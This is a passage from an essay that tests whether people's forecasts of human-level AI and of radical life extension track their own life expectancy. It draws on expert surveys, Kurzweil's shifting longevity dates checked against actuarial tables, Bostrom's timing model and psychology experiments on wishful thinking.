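Asking the same people again avoids this problem, because they grow older but stay in the same generation. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this on a small scale, comparing 49 researchers' answers in 2019 with the ones they gave in 2016. A person who places AI at the end of their own life should keep the same date, so their horizon should shrink by about three years between the surveys. Instead, the group's date moved from 2062 to 2076, and its horizon grew from 46 years to 57. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant. The researchers also learned more about AI between the surveys, and the effect of that is hard to separate from the effect of growing older.

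### Whether hopeful people expect AI sooner

To test for wishful thinking more broadly, AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who believe human-level AI will be good for society also believe it will come soon. Unlike the tests based on age, this could detect hopes that have nothing to do with survival, such as an end to poverty.

The fuller regression in *Forecasting AI Progress* includes this comparison. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, which the researchers scored from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". Suppose someone gives 20% to extremely good, 40% to good, 20% to neutral, 15% to bad and 5% to extremely bad. Their expected benefit is

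0.20 × 2 + 0.40 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 − 0.15 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.55,

which is close to the survey's actual figure of 0.59.

People who expected more benefit had horizons about 3% shorter (coefficient −0.028, standard error 0.123), which is indistinguishable from no difference. The plausible range runs from 24% shorter to 24% longer, or about ten years either way on a 41-year forecast. The survey provides no evidence that hope makes forecasts earlier, but it could have missed an effect of several years.

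This way of measuring hope also loses information. Someone who gives a 50% chance to an extremely good outcome and 50% to an extremely bad one scores zero, the same as someone who is certain that AI will make no difference. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremes. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction.

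A researcher might expect AI to benefit humanity by curing diseases and still not want it to arrive, for fear of losing their own job to it. Respondents to the 2023 survey came closer to stating a wish about timing when they chose the rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 39% preferred faster progress than at present and 35% preferred slower. If wishes influence forecasts, the first group should expect human-level AI sooner than the second.

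Grace and colleagues did not publish a comparison of people's dates with either their expected benefit or their preferred speed, but their anonymised data are public and include usable dates for human-level AI from about 1,700 people. Every participant was also asked about good and bad outcomes, so comparing those answers with the dates would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07. This would be a far better test than the 2019 regression.

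Mills's *AGI-11 survey* describes a survey of 60 participants at a 2011 conference on AGI. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% thought it would be good for humankind. The page reports the two answers separately, and comparing them would show little because only about nine people did not think AGI would be good.

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts when computers would first have experiences of their own and whether the resulting lives would be good on balance. They warn that their panel probably contains too many people who consider the subject important. The welfare question is about the machines' lives, so it can't measure what the experts hope to gain for themselves.

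### Why a correlation would not settle the matter

If the 2023 data did show that hopeful people expect AI sooner, hope could have led them to predict earlier dates. But the date they expected could also have affected their feelings, since a person who believes AI is ten years away has more reason to form a view about it than someone who believes it is a century away. Hope and the predicted date could also both depend on a third belief, such as how powerful current methods are. Someone impressed by those methods may reasonably expect AI to arrive soon and do a great deal of good, without wishful thinking.

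Experimental evidence suggests that forecast dates can affect people's feelings. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. ScienceBlog reports that some read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, others saw 2030 or 2060, and a control group saw no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation. So if a survey found that anxious people give earlier dates, believing those dates might have made them anxious.

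Fear could also produce early dates by itself. People who worry about a danger may pay more attention to signs that it is close, or think it safer to prepare too early than too late. If fear and hope both bring dates forward, a test of expected benefit could miss them entirely. Imagine a survey with equal numbers of three kinds of people:

| Feeling about AI | Score for expected benefit | Horizon |
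|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | +1 | 20 years |
| Indifferent | 0 | 40 years |
| Fearful | −1 | 20 years |

The correlation between expected benefit and horizon is zero here, even though strong hope and strong fear both halve the horizon. A better analysis would also check whether people at both ends of the scale give earlier dates than those in the middle. Fear can also make dates later, if people who dread AI persuade themselves that it is far off. If fear moves some people's dates earlier and others' later, even this analysis might show no effect.

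### How much the wording matters

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about human-level AI by asking when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks and we would expect similar dates.

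Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. This may have made them think harder about the obstacles.

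The researchers also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the chance of human-level AI within ten, twenty and forty years, and the other half gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Logically, both forms should elicit the same information, but respondents who gave probabilities had a horizon of 34 years, compared with 17 for those who gave years.

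The table shows these effects alongside those of seniority and hope. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors, and the 2019 rows come from the analysis that includes all factors.

| What differed between respondents | Survey | Change in horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more seniority | 2016 | 10% longer | 15% shorter to 42% longer |
| One unit more time since first degree | 2019 | 7% shorter | 21% shorter to 11% longer |
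| One unit more expected benefit | 2019 | 3% shorter | 24% shorter to 24% longer |
| Choosing years instead of probabilities | 2016 | 29% shorter | 1% to 49% shorter |
| Choosing years instead of probabilities | 2019 | 43% shorter | 17% to 61% shorter |
| Occupations instead of tasks | 2023 | 3.9 times as long | not reported |

For the fifth row, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 57% shorter, which is a logarithmic coefficient of −0.57 misread as a percentage. The coefficient corresponds to about 43% shorter.

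The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since one unit of seniority is a smaller contrast than a complete change of question. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the people who received each version should have had about the same ages, hopes and fears on average. A difference in motives therefore can't explain why their dates differ.

The public's answers also suggest that many people have no settled view. In the Swedish survey, Fors Connolly and colleagues found that 34% expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected it to match people at all types of jobs. These results are hard to reconcile, because a superintelligent machine could presumably do an ordinary person's work.

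The wording of a survey question can decide whether a group seems to obey the Maes-Garreau law. A researcher aged 35 in 2023 would be 59 in 2047, the date forecast for tasks, but 128 in 2116, the date forecast for occupations. Most respondents could expect to live to see human-level AI by the first forecast, as the weak version of the law requires, but almost none could by the second. A critic who compares the dates of two groups with different interests therefore has to check that both answered the same question, since the wording alone could produce a difference of several decades.

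## Do predicted dates for immortality follow the ages of the people who give them?

Some people predict immortality shortly before they could expect to die, but others predict it more than a decade after. Ray Kurzweil's predictions for longevity escape velocity fit the Maes-Garreau law best. Since 2006 he has moved the date from 2021 to 2032, and each new date has been three to eight years before an average man of his age would die. He has not changed his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity.

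AI Impacts points out that the law could fail for human-level AI, where the evidence for it is weak, and still hold for events that might save a life, such as uploading. Maes's data could have been used to test this, but they are lost. The remaining evidence comes from a handful of people who have publicly predicted a date for immortality.

### Living long enough to live forever

Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman subtitled one of their books "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". The idea is that people only need a treatment that keeps them alive until the next one, rather than a complete cure for ageing within their own lifetime.

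The biologist Aubrey de Grey, who coined the term "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, argued in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007) that people will almost certainly need centuries to learn to maintain the body as completely as they can maintain a vintage car. But he thought therapies that gave middle-aged people 30 extra years of youthful life would have much the same effect, and would probably arrive within a few decades. Someone treated at 55 would then have 30 years to wait for better therapies.

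Kurzweil (2024) describes the stages as bridges in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here's how*. He expects new drugs and better nutrition to keep many people alive through the 2020s. In the 2030s, microscopic robots in the bloodstream would largely overcome disease and ageing. People could then back up their minds on computers as the Singularity approaches in the mid-2040s.

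If this is right, the date matters a great deal to anyone who is old, because dying a year too early could mean missing centuries of life. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil's appearance at the South by Southwest festival in 2024. When someone asked whether anyone in the audience would live for five hundred years, Kurzweil answered "Absolutely", as long as they were still alive in five years.

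Escape velocity alone would help the old less than this suggests. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023, a man of 84 has an 8.3% chance of dying within a year. If medicine stopped this risk from rising, his remaining life expectancy would stay constant, as Kurzweil promises, but half of such men would still die within eight years. If medicine instead froze the risk of men at 40, half of them would still be alive after two centuries. An old person therefore needs treatments that reverse ageing to arrive soon.

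Kurzweil told an interviewer that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but that he would leave instructions for future machines to scan his frozen body and bring back a version of him. He hopes to recreate his father in a similar way, from DNA, boxes of letters and other people's memories. His father died at 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil says this loss first drew him to the subject. So he has at least one motive unrelated to his own life expectancy, and if he trusts this plan to be revived, he has less to lose from a late date.

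### Kurzweil's chances of reaching his dates

Kurzweil was born on 12 February 1948, according to Hochman (2016), in *Reinvent Yourself*, so he turned 78 in 2026. The life table starts with 100,000 newborn boys and lists how many would survive to each age at 2023 death rates. Of these, 56,024 reach 78 and 47,960 reach 81. The chance that an average man of 78 lives to 81 is therefore

47,960 ÷ 56,024 = 86%.

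The same calculation works for his other dates.

| Event | Kurzweil's date | His age that year | Survivors in the table | Chance of living that long from 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 | 81 | 47,960 | 86% |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2032 | 84 | 38,760 | 69% |
| Singularity | 2045 | 97 | 3,335 | 6% |

Kurzweil's own chances are probably better than the table suggests. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reports that the richest Americans live a dozen years longer than the poorest. He also looks after his health more carefully than most people. The table assumes that medicine stays as it was in 2023, which he disputes. On ordinary assumptions, he can expect to live to two of his three dates, but he will reach the third only if he is right about escape velocity or extremely lucky.

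His date for escape velocity is also the prediction he would most want to be right about. If escape velocity came five years later than he predicts, his chance of living to see it would fall from 69% to 40%. The next table shows the same comparison for men of other ages.

| Age in 2026 | Chance of being alive in 2032 | Chance of being alive in 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% | 97% |
| 55 | 95% | 88% |
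| 78 | 69% | 40% |
| 90 | 25% | 3% |

The five-year delay reduces the 78-year-old's chance of living to the predicted date by about 29 percentage points, and the 30-year-old's by little more than one. So the personal stake in an early date grows with age for most of adult life, but it shrinks again among the very old, who are unlikely to live to either date. If the wish to survive distorts forecasts, we should look for the effect mainly in people over seventy, since a 30-year-old can expect to live to almost any date in the next few decades.

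### The dates people have given

The table below covers people who have publicly predicted a year for escape velocity, indefinite life or mind uploading, and whose birth year and year of prediction are on record. It also includes Kurzweil's dates for AI and the Singularity for comparison. The lifespan gap is the person's age at the predicted date minus the age an average American man could expect to reach, given the person's age when making the prediction.

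| Author (born) | Event | Year of statement | Date given | Age at that date | Lifespan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil (1948) | Human-level AI | 2005 | 2029 | 81 | 0 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | 97 | +16 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2006 | 2021 | 73 | −8 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2013 | 2028 | 80 | −3 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2016 | 2029 | 81 | −3 |
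| Ray Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2024 | 2030 | 82 | −5 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Escape velocity | 2026 | 2032 | 84 | −4 |
| Aubrey de Grey (1963) | Escape velocity (50% chance) | 2021 | 2036 | 73 | −8 |
| FM-2030 (1930) | Indefinite life | about 1985 | 2030 | 100 | +19 |
| Dmitry Itskov (1980 or 1981) | Mind uploading | 2012 | 2045 | 64 or 65 | about −13 |
| George Church (1954) | Escape velocity | 2025 | 2050 | 96 | +11 |

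The gaps are approximate because they are all based on 2023 American death rates. Life expectancy was somewhat shorter in 1985 and 2005, so the true gaps for the older statements would be a little higher. De Grey is British and Itskov is Russian, so American rates are only a rough guide for them.

If we count only each person's latest date for immortality, the five gaps range from −13 to +19 years, and only Kurzweil's is within five years of zero. Three of the five people gave dates within their expected lifetimes.

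Older authors tended to give shorter horizons, as the strong version of the law requires. The correlation between age and horizon across the five is −0.60, compared with the −0.017 that AI Impacts found in MIRI's collection of AI forecasts. But with only five people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant. The correlation also weakens to −0.33 if we use Kurzweil's 2006 statement instead of his 2026 one.

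### Which of Kurzweil's dates have moved

Kurzweil's earliest prediction of escape velocity in the table is from July 2006, when he wrote in Scientific American's *Reprogramming Biology* that he expected medicine to be adding more than a year annually to remaining life expectancy "within 15 years", so by 2021. In 2013 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that baby boomers could hope for practical immortality if they held on for another 15 years, and put himself "right on the cusp". Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity* quotes the interview, and a reader complained in the comments that the threshold was always 15 years away.

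The complaint was fair at the time, because the predicted date had slipped by seven years in seven years, but it slipped more slowly afterwards. GeekWire quotes Kurzweil's 2016 forecast of "around 2029", and in 2024 he was still giving 2029 or 2030. Arpu then quotes him telling the newspaper Nikkei that it would happen "by around 2032", a date that Ynet and Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026) also report. This last move may be smaller than it looks, because in a June 2024 essay for *The Economist* he had given a range of 2029 to 2035, whose midpoint is 2032.

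A more specific forecast has failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil said in 2009 that technology could restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

He has kept his other dates, which he gave in his 2005 book as 2029 for AI able to pass as human and 2045 for the Singularity. The 2029 date is also much less unusual now that several leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI by 2030.

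The contrast suggests an explanation that doesn't involve his hopes. Kurzweil's dates for AI and the Singularity rest largely on projections of computing power, which he could extend year by year on a graph. In his 2006 article, he says that the capability of biological technologies such as DNA sequencing would grow a thousandfold in less than a decade, but he never works out how much capability would add a year to someone's life. So the 15 years was a judgement that no projection constrained. Critics in Ynet's article object that he applies the pace of progress in computing to the human body, which is harder to improve. If they are right, his medical dates would keep slipping regardless of his hopes.

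Wishful thinking could still explain Kurzweil's forecasts, because his predicted date for escape velocity has never been later than his expected death. Between 2006 and 2026, the predicted date moved eleven years later, but his expected death also moved about six years later. An average man of 58 can expect to live to 81, while one who has reached 78 can expect to live to nearly 88, because he has already survived the risks that killed many others.

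Someone who started out too optimistic and corrected too slowly could also have made these predictions. If Kurzweil's date slips again, the two explanations will imply different dates. By 2032 he will be 84, and an average man of that age has six and a half years left. If he then says that escape velocity still looks ten years away, he will have given a date that he can't expect to reach.

### The other authors

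De Grey states his forecasts as even chances, which makes them easier to compare over time. SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036* reports his 2021 estimate of a 50% chance that medicine could control ageing in as little as 15 years. In another interview, Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the Dawn of the Era of Human Rejuvenation*, he gave about the same chance for "2035 or so", so his date seems to have been stable between the two interviews. According to Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*, he became more optimistic and cut his estimate from 20 years to 18. The predicted date would be unchanged if he made those two estimates two years apart, but we don't know when he made the first.

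De Grey's forecast gives escape velocity a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, but he may not live that long. An average American man who was 58 in 2021 has a 77% chance of reaching 73, so the chance that escape velocity arrives by 2036 and de Grey is still alive then is only about 39%. This fits Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, in which he readily admits that his research is unlikely to extend his own life.

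The futurist FM-2030, originally named Fereidoun M. Esfandiary, gave the only date we know to be connected with the forecaster's own life, but the connection is with his birth. According to Tiven's *Fereidoun M. Esfandiary becoming FM–2030*, he settled on the name in about 1985, and 2030 would be the hundredth anniversary of his birth. He had also considered FM 2020, FM 2050 and FM 2121. A forecaster choosing a year by evidence would be unlikely to consider such different years, and Tiven thinks he mostly liked the sound of the one he picked.

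FM-2030 took the year he predicted as his name, so he could not easily revise the date. He told the Miami New Times, in *His Name Is FM-2030*, that people still alive in 2030 would have a very good chance of living indefinitely. He refused to discuss his age. He died in 2000, aged 69, and the Alcor Life Extension Foundation keeps his body frozen.

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian entrepreneur, founded the 2045 Initiative in February 2011. ABC News' *Human Immortality in 33 Years Claims Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative* (2012) describes a plan to begin with remotely controlled robots and end with human minds living in holographic bodies by 2045. Fortune's *This is what the world will look like in 2045* (2013) calls the year a deadline. Itskov gave roughly the same date in 2016, when The Independent quoted him as "100 per cent confident" that within 30 years he would make sure everyone could live forever.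 His date is a goal as much as a forecast, like Yudkowsky's target dates for AI.

Itskov's date, 2045, falls just before the death he expects. International Business Times reports that in 2016, when he was 35, he told the BBC he would be dead within 35 years without such technology. That gives a date of about 2051, when he would be seventy, the age Maes used. By his own reckoning, the gap is about −6 years, half the figure from the life table. But 2045 is also Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, and Kurzweil is more than thirty years older, so the year can't fall near the end of both men's ordinary lifespans. Itskov may have borrowed a well-known date, or found it a convenient distance away.

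Other people in the field predict dates too late to help them much, if at all. Church, a Harvard geneticist, said in 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised by escape velocity in 2050, when he would be 96. David Sinclair, another Harvard geneticist, believes somebody already born will live to 150, which might not happen until the 2170s. The blogger at Fight Aging!, who campaigns for life extension, wrote in 2013 that Kurzweil's dates were a few decades too early, unfortunately for "those of us who will age to death" first. All three work for longer lives or hope for them, so people who want longer lives don't always predict dates that would benefit them.

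One of the blog's readers wrote that he had once assumed he would never have to worry about dying of old age because he had fifty years left. By 2013 he was 42 years away from eighty and becoming much more pessimistic because medical progress seemed so slow, even though he had a growing personal stake in an early date.

Some of these dates may also refer to different events. Kurzweil expects "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity first. dw2blog's *How likely is it that longevity escape velocity (LEV) will be achieved* is about when treatments that can make every adult biologically younger will be widely available. The second event could easily come decades after the first. An author who counts himself among the diligent has a personal reason to care about the first event, and giving a date for it doesn't make him wrong about the second.

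### What famous cases can show

Kurzweil, de Grey, FM-2030 and Itskov became famous partly because of their predicted dates, so journalists and audiences helped select who appears in the table. The New Yorker describes the network around Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who promotes longevity research, as mostly greying, well-off men. They presumably have little interest in a speaker who expects ageing to end long after they die. A collection of famous predictions would therefore contain many dates within its audience's lifetimes even if nobody had reasoned wishfully.

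As with the AI forecasts, no one who says "never" is included. Ynet summarises their case. Vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and lower infant mortality produced most of the twentieth century's gains in life expectancy, largely by preventing early deaths. Adding years is much harder when most people die of diseases of old age, and gains in the longest-living countries have already slowed.

So we can't use the table to estimate what share of forecasters give dates that suit them. It is more useful for following one person over time, since selection can't easily explain why Kurzweil's medical date slipped and his AI date did not. Church's date is also a counterexample to the claim that everyone hoping for longer lives expects to benefit, though it doesn't refute the claim that most do.

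A better study would ask everyone at a conference on ageing when they expect immortality to be achieved, allow "never" as an answer, and record each person's age and how much they want to live longer. The researchers could ask the same people again ten years later. If a wish to survive shapes the forecasts, the link between age and predicted date should be stronger among people who want very long lives than among colleagues of the same age who don't.

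### Who would gain from early AI

Leaders of AI companies increasingly connect human-level AI with medicine. According to NDTV, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke at Google's developer conference in May 2026 of building AGI "with the goal of one day solving all disease", and afterwards estimated that AGI would arrive in 2029 or 2030. He gave no date for the end of disease. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also funded research against ageing and, according to NDTV, thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2028.

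These statements show that people often hold both hopes, but the dates are poor evidence for the Maes-Garreau law. Hassabis was born in 1976, and an average American man of 50 can expect to live another 30 years. He could have given a date 25 years later and still expected to live to see it.

Nick Bostrom has worked out who would benefit from early superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have about 1,400, because medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately then gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, provided that

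(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

or a risk below about 97%. For a man of 78 with 9.6 years left, the same formula allows a risk of up to 99.3%.

Age makes little difference to the choice between launching AI now and never launching it. It matters more in Bostrom's later models, where people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The young will probably live to see the safer version, but the old and the sick may die before it arrives. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, these people should prefer an earlier launch.

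This claim is about who gains, not who predicts an early date. Bostrom doesn't forecast one in the paper, but considers scenarios in which AGI becomes possible in 0, 5, 10 or 20 years. He also warns that people's stated preferences may not match their interests. For example, a grandmother might want AI to come more slowly for the sake of her grandchildren, or might think it more dangerous than he does.

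The wish to survive can also make someone hope for a late date. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for going faster abhorrent in present circumstances. An average American man of 58 has a 92% chance of living to 65, so someone who thinks AI might kill everyone before then has a lot to lose from its early arrival. Two people of the same age who both badly want to live could therefore hope for different dates, one early and one late.

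## Does wanting an event make people expect it sooner?

People are more likely to predict an event if they want it to happen, but wanting it has much less effect on the probability they assign to it. Psychologists have mostly tested this with card games, sports and other events that finish within minutes or days, and almost never with experts or with dates decades away. If the effects carry over to AI forecasts, they would probably shift dates by years rather than decades.

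Outside the laboratory, hopes and expectations usually go together. Before the US presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that this doesn't show that wishes cause expectations. A link between hoping for AI and expecting it early wouldn't show this either. Experimenters avoid the problem by creating the wish themselves, usually by paying people if a randomly chosen outcome happens.

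### Building a case for what one wants

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the standard account of how wishes affect beliefs, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people try to justify the conclusion they want well enough to persuade a neutral observer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and combine these into new arguments. They accept the conclusion if the case for it looks good enough, and otherwise often accept the unwelcome one. They don't notice that what they wanted influenced their search, or that they could have made an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

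A student who wants to do well at university may remember more past successes than failures and think of reasons their personality suits academic life. Critics in the 1970s objected that such findings could be explained without motivation, since a student who has usually succeeded has good reason to expect more success. An AI researcher who has seen one hard problem after another solved could defend expecting more progress in the same way.

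Arie Kruglanski and colleagues proposed that people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever outcome they want, but stop at different points. Kunda thought that wishes could also change which beliefs people consult. Two forecasters with opposite hopes might therefore extrapolate different trends, as well as check the same trend with different degrees of care.

### Where a wish can enter a dated forecast

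Bostrom's 1998 figures for brain-like hardware could support almost any year from 2004 to 2034, if the possible wait for access to the machines is included. Bostrom reported the range, but a forecaster who strongly wanted an early or late date might have found the assumptions at that end more convincing and reported only those.

The forecaster must also decide which obstacles to count. AI needs new ideas as well as better hardware, and nobody has reliable data on how long those ideas will take to find. An optimist can assume that faster computers will make the software easy, while someone who would rather AI came late can keep listing obstacles that each add a few years to the forecast, and there is no rule for deciding when the list is complete.

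Wishes can also affect when people stop checking a result. Krizan and Windschitl describe an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which people tested themselves for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Those who believed the deficiency was bad for them took longer to decide that the test had finished, were more likely to repeat it and rated it as less accurate than those who thought the deficiency didn't matter. Similarly, a forecaster who wants the Singularity to come soon might publish a first calculation that gives 2040 but recheck one that gives 2140.

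Finally, the forecaster has to turn a vague belief into a number, and can skew that number up or down. Psychologists don't yet know which of these steps matters most. *The Cognitive Mechanisms Behind Wishful Predictions*, a 2026 article in *Cognition*, calls the mechanism unclear and uses the predictions of 147 people to distinguish a biased search for evidence from a biased standard for judging it.

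### Predictions and probabilities

Many of the experiments use a card game from 1951. Children drew from packs with different proportions of picture cards, and said before each draw whether they expected a picture. A picture won them a point with some packs and lost them a point with others. When only one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Undergraduates showed a much weaker bias in the same game, expecting a picture 61% of the time when it would help them and 48% when it would hurt them.

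Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of experiments like these, leaving out the study of children because its effect was so large. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals.

| Task | What people were asked for | People | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | A yes-or-no prediction | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high (1.89 to 2.71) |
| Games of chance | A probability or level of confidence | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations higher (−0.10 to 0.12) |
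| Contests and other realistic events | A probability | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations higher (0.08 to 0.31) |

The first result is roughly what we would see if 60% of people predicted a card when they wanted it and 40% when they didn't. But the bias vanished when people playing such games gave a probability instead of a prediction. Most adults know that if five of the ten cards in a pack are pictures, the chance of drawing a picture is 50%, whatever they hope to draw.

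Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions*, attribute the difference between predictions and probability estimates to biased guessing. People judge the odds realistically, but when a prediction feels arbitrary, they guess in the direction they want. Their five experiments supported this explanation. Park, Windschitl and colleagues (2023), in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, again found more bias in predictions than in probability estimates.

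The evidence fits many years for human-level AI about equally well, so a person who names a single year is in a similar position to someone guessing a card from an evenly split pack. We might therefore expect more bias in the published dates that Kelly and Armstrong collected than in surveys that ask for probabilities. If so, we can't infer much about people who announce a year in a book from the lack of a clear link between hope and dates in surveys.

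However, probabilities may resist bias in card games only because people can work out the right answer from the pack. They have no similar way to work out the probability of AI by 2045, so the realistic events in the last row are a better comparison. These studies disagree with each other.

In one study, people would win $15 if a particular contestant won a contest of ten rounds. They showed no bias before the contest began, but those who first heard the result of one round used it to support the outcome they wanted. This fits Kunda's account, since people had nothing to build a case from until they had some evidence. In another study, researchers divided people into two arbitrary teams for a game of darts. Each team rated its own players' chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the other team did. A third study found no bias in forecasts of the stock market, although a prize for accuracy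 may have suppressed it.

Krizan and Windschitl ran a trivia contest in which people earned more if their teammate won. People were too optimistic about their teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast food chains, but too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music. They seem to have thought mostly about how much their teammate knew and forgotten that the opponent would find the same questions easy or hard. If enthusiasm for AI works like this, enthusiasts would look closely at what current machines can do, and their predicted dates might be too early during a boom and too late after a setback.

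### Whether experience removes the bias

The prizes in these experiments were small, and people had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, studied people with stronger wishes by asking American football fans to predict games throughout the 2008 season. They analysed responses from the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 of the 17 weeks. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and the most accurate forecaster each week won an extra $50.

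Every week, fans picked their favourite team to win at least 60% of the time, although these teams won exactly half their games on average. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, and still 16 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for the team's strength, the bookmakers' odds and how familiar the fan was with the team. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. Fans got better at telling which games their favourites would win, but still predicted too many wins.

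The bias was largest in evenly matched games, where fans picked their favourite team about 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how likely they thought a win was, because a fan who thinks the chance is 51% should pick the team every time. A tiny shift in belief can therefore change many picks. However, the fans' predicted margins, which can reflect small differences in belief, were biased in the same direction.

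Some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty, without believing it would win. Massey and colleagues doubt that loyalty explains all of the bias, because it grew in weeks when fans wanted a win more and extended to other teams they liked. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign favourite teams, so their study is weaker evidence about cause than the card games, although it tested much stronger wishes.

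### Judging mixed evidence

Forecasting AI is more like weighing conflicting studies than guessing cards. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tested how people weigh such studies when the answer affects their own plans. They recruited 36 people who expected to have children and believed that care at home was better for a child than day care. Half planned to use day care anyway, which gave them a reason to want their belief to be wrong.

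All participants read about two invented studies with opposite results. One assigned children to home care or day care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. The researchers swapped which study favoured day care, so that neither method always supported the same answer. People who planned to use day care thought better of whichever method favoured it.

After reading the evidence, people who planned to use day care lowered their average rating from 7.72 to 4.89, about neutral, on a scale from 1 (day care far superior) to 9 (home care far superior). Those who planned to use only home care read the same evidence, but their average fell only from 7.89 to 7.17.

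Of these experiments, this one most resembles an argument about AI timelines, where one person can point to a benchmark that machines have mastered and another to a simple task they still fail. It had only 18 people in each group. The researchers also did not assign people's plans, so those who intended to use day care may have differed in other ways, such as holding their original belief less firmly.

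### Fear and comfort

People can also reassure themselves that something they fear won't happen. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, participants saw a striped pattern for a fraction of a second and earned money for saying whether it tilted left or right. One of the tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later. Their answers didn't affect the shock, so their best strategy was to report what they saw.

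Participants were about 4 percentage points less accurate when the pattern could bring a shock. In three further experiments, which replaced the shock with a loss of money, the gap ranged from 4 to 17 points. Across all four experiments, participants correctly identified 78% of safe patterns and 70% of threatening ones. The bias was stronger when the patterns were harder to read. In the shock experiment, it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and between 2 and 3 points for the others.

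Paying people more for accuracy did not reduce the bias in the first three experiments, even when the reward was 200 times larger. It helped only in the fourth, where people could take up to 40 seconds to count coloured dots, and only among people whose extra effort made them more accurate. Rewards may therefore not help much with questions like when AI will arrive, which more effort may not settle.

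In the fifth experiment, which compared losses with gains, the bias appeared again for losses but not for gains, where people were slightly pessimistic. This could explain why earlier experiments, most of which offered prizes, gave mixed results. It also suggests that people who dread AI might be more biased than people who look forward to its benefits. The evidence about AI is vague enough for fearful people to take comfort in a late date.

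The hope of escaping death is harder to classify. These results predict little bias if a forecaster sees immortality as a prize, and more if the forecaster sees it as a way to avoid a terrible loss. None of these experiments tested predictions of when a technology would arrive, so we don't know whether either view changes the date a forecaster gives.

### Reminders of death

In a separate group of experiments, researchers remind people of their own death and measure how their beliefs change. Most of these experiments are based on terror management theory, which holds that people control their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that promise something lasting. *Things Will Get Better* (Rutjens, van der Pligt and van Harreveld, 2009) reported that people defended the idea of human progress more strongly after such reminders. *Mortality Salience, Religiosity, and Indefinite Life Extension*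 (Lifshin and colleagues, 2018) reported that the reminders increased support for indefinite life extension among less religious people.

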